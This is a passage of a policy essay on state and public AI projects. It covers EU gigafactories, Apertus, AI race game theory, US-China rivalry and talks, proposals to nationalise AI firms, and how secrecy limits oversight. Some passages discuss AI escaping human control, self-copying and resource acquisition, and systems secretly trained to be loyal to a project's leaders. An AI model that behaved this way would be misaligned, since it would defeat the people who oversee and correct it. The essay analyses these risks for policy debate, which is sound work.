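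The institute had already moved in the opposite direction. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million, partly to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models. Within months, the taskforce had turned to safety research. A state body that might have developed models was therefore inspecting them instead, even before the government adopted the language of security.

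### Apertus and the choice not to compete

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, Sanders and Schneier's favourite example of public AI. They wanted scientists, companies and public services to be able to inspect the model completely, so they published its training methods, code, intermediate versions and finished weights under a licence that permits commercial use. They left out material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and included languages that commercial developers often neglect, such as Romansh. University researchers made these decisions, using public research funding. Publication also protects the civic purpose, because the Swiss government could not now reserve the model for its security agencies. But a university project can lose its staff or funding, and nobody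 has a duty to keep the model up to date. Apertus is also not fully independent, because the researchers trained it on American-designed chips.

### When independence becomes a race

Seeking sovereignty, which means not depending on others, is different from racing to be first. In June 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology that keeps its hospitals and electricity grids running (The National, 2026). A hospital that can keep treating patients after an American cloud company cuts off its service has the independence she wants, even if its software is two years behind the best. It also doesn't need to hurry when an American laboratory releases a better model.

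The two aims come together when a government decides that it must not depend on others for the most capable models. It then has to keep up with the frontier. Some European officials are considering this. In April 2026 the EU's AI Office convened experts to recommend how to build frontier AI capability in Europe, and in July it summarised the views of more than 100 of them (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). The Commission has also started a "frontier AI grand challenge" (The Brussels Times, *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*).

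Targets can have the same effect. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed in November 2026 that Europe should have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, one of ten initiatives listed in EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The think tank Centre for Future Generations puts Europe's share of AI compute at 5%. If the world's capacity grew tenfold by 2030, Europe would need thirty times what it has now, and would have to keep building to hold its share.

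Snabe has also said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

Most of Snabe's blueprint is about using AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, robotics, defence and space. A country can put AI into its hospitals without owning the best model. Snabe asks for simpler rules, but also for AI models to be certified. The gigafactories must comply with the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. This is industrial competition, and there is little evidence so far that European public bodies have accepted more danger to get ahead.

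They are also poorly placed to race. EuroHPC's tender requires European jurisdiction over the sites and a plan for European-controlled software, but it only encourages consortia to use European chips in the second phase. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Europe would therefore be trying to catch the United States with hardware from American companies, which Washington could restrict. If it did, Europeans would have a much stronger argument for building everything themselves, and the search for independence could quickly turn into a race.

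### The four questions

| Question | EU gigafactories | British compute and Sovereign AI Unit | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs it? | Consortia, with governments as customers | Universities host the government-funded machines; the unit invests in companies and projects | Public universities and a national computing centre |
| Who may use it? | Public bodies, researchers and small firms free in the EU's share; paying customers in the rest; dual-use work allowed | Researchers, with priority for the AI Security Institute | Anyone |
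| To whom does it answer? | The Commission and the governments that pay | Ministers and Parliament | The universities, with the work open to inspection |
| What counts as success? | European control, industrial strength and wider access | More compute and a larger British stake in frontier AI | Openness, lawful data and neglected languages |

The gigafactories are a public-private industrial programme with civic rules for part of the computing time, so they fit neither public AI nor a state frontier project very well. The British programmes provide compute in a way that is closer to public AI, but the Sovereign AI Unit judges itself partly by Britain's position at the frontier, as a state frontier project would.

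Nobody can yet check how the European rules work in practice. The deadline for large gigafactory bids was 3 December 2026. EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized ones to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so a consortium that signs in spring 2027 might not open its gigafactory until autumn 2028. Every January, each operator must send EuroHPC's board an audit and data on who used the EU's computing time in the previous year. The first reports could show how much of that time went to security projects and whether small firms and universities got their share.

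## Does a government project add a racer or remove one?

Aschenbrenner thought a government project would make the race to AGI safer, because a single project with a clear lead could pause to run tests. His critics think it would frighten China into racing harder. Both effects appear in a simple mathematical model from 2013, in which the danger depends on how many teams are racing and how much they mind losing to each other. A government project could change both.

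### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first AI. It assumes that this AI would be extremely powerful and that a team could finish sooner by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each also picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.9. Their values of c − s are 0.2 and −0.1, so the less capable team wins, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

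The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ = 1, the most skilled team possible, taking every precaution, ties with the least skilled team taking none. If μ is much larger, skipping precautions gains a team very little.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

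Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose every team has settled on the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the winning project succeeds with probability s and a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n,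 and

s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives a number above 1, every team simply takes full precautions.

### Adding, replacing and merging teams

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 1. In the two rows marked with an asterisk, one team always keeps s = 1. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider such a team, so these two results are new calculations based on their assumptions.

| What the government does | Risk before | Risk after |
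|---|---|---|
| Adds a third racing team to two others (e = 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Adds a third team that never cuts corners (e = 1)* | 1/2 | about 0.50 |
| Replaces one of two racing teams with a team that never cuts corners (e = 1)* | 1/2 | about 0.12 |
| Merges four racing teams into two (e = 1) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Leaves two teams but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Merges four teams into two but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

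Adding a team to the race is dangerous even if the new team is no more reckless than the others. With three teams instead of two, each expects to win only a third of the time, so its own unsafe design is less likely to matter to it. Skimping on safety still improves its chance of winning as much as before, so all three teams skimp more than two would.

In the model, a public laboratory that takes every precaution barely changes the risk. The two racing teams settle at a safety level of about 0.48, the solution of s = 1/2 − s³/6, slightly below the 0.5 they would choose without the laboratory. The laboratory is so slow that it wins only about 4% of the time, and those safe wins roughly cancel out the extra risk from the other two. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a responsible public laboratory will make private developers more careful by example. The laboratory might still help in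 ways the model doesn't include, such as publishing safety methods that make precautions easier for everyone.

Replacing a racing team with a careful one does much more good. The remaining racer has only a careful rival to beat, so it raises its safety level to about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the total risk falls to about 12%. A government could produce this result by taking over a reckless laboratory, but it would have to stay cautious while its rival kept racing, even though most people who want a government project want it to win.

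Merging teams also reduces the danger, unless it raises enmity enough to cancel the benefit. In the formula, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) appear only as a product, so merging four commercial rivals into two national projects would leave the danger unchanged if enmity doubled. A national project could easily raise enmity. Engineers move between competing American companies, and some investors own shares in several of them. People at these companies would rather win, but few would regard a rival's safe success as a catastrophe. A government might, if it believed that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

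### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, the risk is 1/2 if teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, and 2/3 if they know either their own or everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, teams that don't know any capabilities take no risks, but the risk is about 0.56 if they know only their own and 0.42 if they know everyone's.

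An extra team makes the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. If it leads by Δ, it can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, the second-place team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 for the same lead.

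Developers now publish test results for their AI systems, and governments spy on one another, so it is less realistic than it was in 2013 to assume that rivals know nothing about how capable the others are. A classified project could hide its capabilities, which might reduce the danger in Armstrong and his co-authors' model of the race. But they point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

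### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured e or μ for real developers, so the model is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Its teams are also more alike than real ones, because they all draw their capabilities from the same range. A government that bought most of a country's chips would be much stronger than an average entrant and would weaken its private competitors. In the model, teams also cannot negotiate, sabotage each other or agree to stop, and no regulator can overrule them.

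The model also has a single finish line. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* objects to this and treats AI as a long effort to spread useful tools through schools, businesses and armed forces. On this view, a country with the best AI could gain less from it than a country that used weaker AI widely. Being second would then do a country little harm, and governments would have much less reason to take risks. The objection is persuasive for AI as people use it now, but weaker for a system that could rapidly improve itself, because a country that was months behind might never catch up.

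Another limit is that disaster can never be worse than the worst defeat. At e = 1 they are equally bad, yet most people would prefer almost any foreign victory to human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model without this limit, in which the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. Two countries each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts.

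If both governments fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race, even if they know it will probably end badly. This is most likely when they are almost level and the winner gains a great deal. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but race because they don't trust each other. The leader may also pause while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

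Roussel and his co-authors accept that the conditions for a stable pause are limited now, but think that growing fear of losing control is making one more plausible. Their model generously assumes that a pause is completely safe, but it corrects an important flaw in the older model, which gave teams no way to stop. It also implies that a government project could be dangerous before it had built anything, if it convinced a rival that the winner would dominate the loser.

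### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner, the congressional commission and others who wanted America to reach superintelligence first. They do not dispute the two assumptions behind such a race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

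They see war as the main danger. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. They think America could avoid this in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the two countries would not be racing. America might keep the project secret, but its size would make it very hard to hide. Or China might believe it could win, which would probably mean that the two countries were almost level and America had no time to spare for safety.

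Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make loss of control more likely. Superintelligence would give a lasting military advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But sudden improvement would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that even if researchers succeeded, the few people in command of the system could overwhelm the institutions of their own democracy.

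This argument works against people who are certain about both assumptions, but most governments are not certain. Officials may think superintelligence is plausible enough to justify billions of dollars in research, but too doubtful to justify bombing a nuclear power to stop it. Two half-convinced governments could drift into a race without either seriously considering an attack. Loss of control would remain a danger, because it does not depend on what the rival believes.

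Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

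The conclusion depends heavily on what a country expects to gain by racing alone. If that gain were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. At 11, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the gain is small because of the dangers they describe. A president whose engineers promised they could control the system might reasonably estimate a much larger gain.

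Their own example shows how a government could rationally decide to race. The US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. It goes ahead because the first risk is smaller. An agreement that China was likely to keep could lower the chance that China builds it.

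To keep such an agreement, each country would need to know whether the other was cheating. Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control for AI in general to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and both are spreading through the economy. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, since it would need the largest data centres. But they admit this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

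If a government runs university research, weapons work and large training runs on one closed platform, foreign intelligence agencies will struggle to tell whether the government is also building a superintelligence. Public records of who uses the machines would help, and civic programmes can usually publish them.

### Would a rival sabotage the project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would have two reasons to interfere with a bid for AI dominance. If the country making the bid lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage either way. Options range from secretly spoiling a training run to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres.

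They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their view, no country would try for a monopoly if it expected others to wreck the attempt. To keep the stand-off stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond to particular actions, make data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities.

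Governments have at least thought about preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, though they did not do it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a government would stop a rival's project. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine America or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same to prevent a permanent defeat. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already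 a possible cause of war.

An attack looks unlikely while AI progress seems gradual, and more likely if one side appears to be pulling far ahead. Cheap, deniable sabotage is a more immediate concern than missiles. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might mistake a software fault for foreign sabotage.

In principle, rivals would have the same reasons to sabotage a private project that was powerful enough. But a company that sells its model to the public, including foreign customers, would alarm them less than a secret project under military guard. Government control would make the project's purpose look more threatening and put any civic work on the same site at risk. If a university shared a data centre with a state frontier project, its researchers could lose their computers in an attack aimed at the state project.

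Better security could also make conflict more likely. Protection from Chinese spies was one of Aschenbrenner's main arguments for a government project. But Katzke and Futerman point out that theft also gives China a way to keep up without fighting. Successful theft would end America's lead, but making theft impossible would give China a stronger reason to use force. A government therefore cannot treat security and peace with its rivals as separate problems. Model weights still need protection, since criminals could steal them too.

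### Can a lead buy time for safety?

But Aschenbrenner, who favours a government project, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

The 2013 model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, a larger lead lets the best team take more precautions, but how many it can take also depends on enmity. A project that widened America's lead while making China more hostile might therefore be no safer. Whoever is ahead also has to choose to slow down, which is hard for an official who has promised Congress a victory over China.

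Rendall and colleagues doubt the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. America would also have to want strict safety rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly might protect the world from a Chinese dictatorship but could also make an American one possible.

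America may also find it hard to have both a comfortable lead and a peaceful rival. China would have little reason to attack if it still hoped to win, but it would have that hope only if America's lead were small. Aschenbrenner's argument works best if China is both far behind and not very worried, and in that case America has less need to hurry.

### Is China racing?

The 2024 commission recommended a race without offering evidence that China had a crash programme for AGI. Two years later, the public evidence still does not show one. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China could start racing if its leaders came to believe that America was.

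Chinese officials have been writing about loss of control over AI for some time. The country's internet regulator supervised a safety framework in September 2024 that did not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to be able to detect and stop improper behaviour. Two months later, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

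State media have gone further. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued in February that it would be better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety. In mid-November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in a publication this authoritative. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

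Words like these are weak evidence of restraint. A country that is behind has reason to recommend caution to the leader, whether or not it would be cautious itself. And when Anthropic urged a slowdown, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the appeal a "Cold War" tactic, as The Straits Times noted. The guidelines on agents are better evidence than the speeches, because they place duties on Chinese developers.

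Evidence of ambition is stronger among Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The following month, prominent researchers called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that an American pause would help China. By November 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies seem to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

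None of this amounts to a state frontier project. Alibaba's plan is evidence that China has companies in the race, as America does. The distinction matters for American policy because a government project launched in response to Alibaba might start a contest between states rather than join an existing one. It may still not reassure a military planner in Washington, since the Chinese state has a lot of influence over those companies and could probably bring them together quickly.

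China's chip purchases point the same way, though not conclusively. The H200, from Nvidia's second tier of AI chips, was the most advanced chip China could buy under an American licence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few orders for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were trying to develop their own chips and were probably many years behind. A government in a desperate hurry would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the weak demand suggests China cares more about independence than speed. But Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict that week.

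America has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Both governments seem to want an advantage in AI, but neither has publicly committed to building superintelligence first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, April 2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, recommended that the United States and China begin with a dialogue between their officials and technical experts. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg,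 2026). That month the leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

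This promise restricts only how the two countries use AI in war, so either could train a superintelligence without breaking it. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The talks could still reduce the danger, mainly by lowering enmity and preventing misunderstandings. If a large training run failed and officials suspected sabotage, a working channel would let them ask before retaliating. It could also help companies and researchers warn each other about accidents. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) calls for direct channels for that purpose, along with a slower race. A limit on training runs would do more, but it would need inspections, and neither government has announced any. Trump and Xi are due to meet again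 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

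## Would a government project check private AI power or join it?

A government can gain power over frontier AI by building models itself, contracting for them, owning shares in AI companies or taking the companies over. Building models gives it an alternative to the companies. Contracts and shares usually tie it more closely to them, and a takeover transfers their power to the state without reducing it. The effect of each approach depends heavily on who in government takes charge and whether outsiders can see what they do.

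### Four forms of public power

| What the government does | Who gains control | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Builds its own models | Officials and the staff they hire | Budgets, users and research if the work is open; very little if it is secret |
| Contracts for models | The company decides how to make the model; officials decide how to use it, within the contract | Often the value of the contract, but rarely its full terms or how officials use the model |
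| Owns shares | Whoever votes the government's shares, alongside the other owners | What the company tells investors, and whatever the public owner chooses to publish |
| Takes companies over | The executive, unless the law creates an independent owner | Whatever the law makes the new owner publish |

A government with its own model depends less on suppliers, which is why Sitaraman and Pascal thought that even a system reserved for officials would put pressure on private contractors. But such a system would limit these companies' power only over the state, not over others who depend on them, such as hospitals and small firms.

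Government contracts with AI companies are already common. Officials can attach conditions to them, such as access for safety inspectors, and can threaten to buy elsewhere. But the company keeps its engineers and methods, and public money helps it improve both. Companies can also influence the government, as in the Genesis Mission, where they donate tools in the hope of future sales.

### Owning half the companies

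On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. Companies with $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A company with other businesses would have to separate them first, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

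An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder proposals, but it would need another owner's support to pass one. Managers and directors normally decide whether to release a model, without a shareholder vote, so the board seats that Fortune (2026) described in Sanders's plan could matter more than the votes.

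The commission's independence would depend heavily on the president, who would choose its members from the list. If the president could also dismiss commissioners, the White House would in effect control half the votes in every large AI company.

Senator Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down", but the dividend would give them a reason not to use it. The payments would rise and fall with the companies' value, so a commission that delayed a profitable model might shrink everyone's cheque. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier raised a similar objection when they argued for a public option instead. Alaska, one of the senator's precedents, pays its residents from oil wealth, and its politicians regularly fight over the size of the payment. But the public would also suffer from a serious accident or mass unemployment, which private investors can largely ignore. A commission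 that took those harms into account would have a better reason than any private investor to accept a smaller profit.

Trump's officials have considered something much looser. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or taking part of the profits. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI was thinking of giving the government 5%. A stake that small carries few votes. It might influence the government more than the company, because the administration that decides whether to delay a dangerous model would also own part of the company that made it. There would also be no independent commission unless Congress created one.

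### Taking the companies over

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. He argues that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe are true or a way to raise the companies' value. Either possibility counts against leaving the present owners in charge. He considers this a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to settle it.

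That law would probably not be enough. It can force companies to accept contracts, but it does not transfer ownership, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Ackerman also dislikes how far AI companies have embedded themselves in the security state, but a defence law is an odd remedy because it would put the companies under the president, who could direct them towards more military work. Congress could avoid this by creating a civilian owner with a public charter and its own inspectors. The public's protection would then depend on the charter, and a badly written one could leave people worse off than before the seizure.

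Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government takes over firms, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it holds shares or makes profit-sharing deals. He thinks both would make officials decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Competition does this better, in his view, because many firms can try different ideas and discover which work. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

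Thierer describes a more competitive market than frontier AI really has, since a few companies dominate it. Nationalisation would leave even less competition, though.

### One Western project or several?

Supporters of a single national project want to merge the leading developers as well as control them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare one Western project with several in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They guess that one project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

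Security is the argument Aschenbrenner relied on most. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and try harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, spies would also have more staff and buildings to exploit. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think centralising would probably do more to keep dangerous models from criminals and weaker states than from China.

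Even if Aschenbrenner is right that companies need the state's help against Chinese spies, the state could help several of them at once. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it could provide strong security to all of them, or require them to pay for their own, since they'd have enormous profits to protect.

A merger might lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. If the government pooled the companies' chips, the project could train larger models. But a large bureaucracy might work slowly, and it would lose the ideas that rival teams produce. China might also pool its own chips, or try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan. Davidson and Hadshar also think that leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it harder to use a longer lead to pause development.

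Davidson and Hadshar's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power, making it easier for a small group to seize it permanently. Rival developers have the skill to spot each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to the public to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its best system for itself. And since there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several would.

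A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publish its risk assessments, and bar the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly has no rivals, so somebody would have to enforce its rules. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

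The best reply is that private development could also end in a monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI, public or private, becomes a world government in practice. If one company is likely to get that far ahead anyway, merging the others into a public project would have little downside and would at least give voters some say. Davidson and Hadshar accept that centralising matters less if power will concentrate regardless, but they don't think a single winner is inevitable.

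### An Apollo programme instead

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) support a huge national AGI programme but oppose a secret, military one. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former American diplomat. They would copy the Apollo programme, which a civilian agency ran largely in public and which cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project.

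Their main argument is that the public would distrust a military AI project. They think the association with nuclear weapons dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, and they expect people to distrust AI for similar reasons if soldiers develop it in secret. They also warn that a Manhattan Project would start a contest in building power plants and data centres, which China is very good at. An Apollo programme would have much in common with public AI, since it would spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses, and pay for research that companies neglect.

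But Apollo was also a race with the Soviet Union, even though it was civilian and fairly open. Openness was also less risky then, because a Moon rocket, unlike an AI model, could not be stolen by copying a file. Chessen and Martell want strong protection against theft of the most expensive models, so part of their programme would have to be closed.

Still, openness gave outsiders a chance to correct mistakes. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a test in 1967, congressional committees questioned NASA's managers in public hearings. A secret programme could have had the same accident without most of Congress hearing about it.

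### What secrecy does to oversight

Supporters of a government project have a good answer to many of these objections, that elected governments, unlike companies, are accountable to the public. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and legislators can cut off its money. Companies must obey the law, but outsiders have no say in what they do within it. This argument is weakest for a classified AGI project, because legislators, judges and voters can only correct what they know about.

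The law lets the Pentagon disclose some of its most secret programmes only to the chair and senior minority member of each congressional defence committee. Those members can't warn voters, and they would struggle to get a second opinion from an outside engineer, who would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission. If an AGI project were run this way, they would have to judge it mainly on what its managers told them.

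A court has to wait for somebody to sue, and people who don't know that a secret system has affected them have no case to bring. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that disclosure would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court upheld such a claim in 1953, when the widows of three civilians who had died in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. Decades later, after the air force had declassified the report, the families found that it described a failure to make changes meant to prevent engine fires and revealed no secret technology.

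Journalists have even less access. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified documents, and an official who leaks one risks prison.

These limits reinforce each other, as the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records showed. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that officials were interpreting a surveillance law in secret, but the senators could not say how. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme. Congress and the courts restrained the agency only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke secrecy rules in 2013 by leaking a court order to journalists. The leak gave opponents the evidence they needed to sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

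A secret AI model would also be difficult to check because only people with clearances could test it. When a company sells a model, thousands of customers, researchers and rivals try it, and they often find faults its developer missed. Davidson and Hadshar worry that the leaders of a single project could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them, and that too few independent experts would be able to notice.

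Companies also keep secrets, and Ackerman is right that the public cannot see inside their laboratories. But a former employee who reveals a trade secret usually risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution for espionage, and a judge can order a company to produce documents without having to weigh national security.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the Pentagon gave it the February 2026 deadline to accept unrestricted use of Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross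 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account and describes most of these facts as undisputed.

Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

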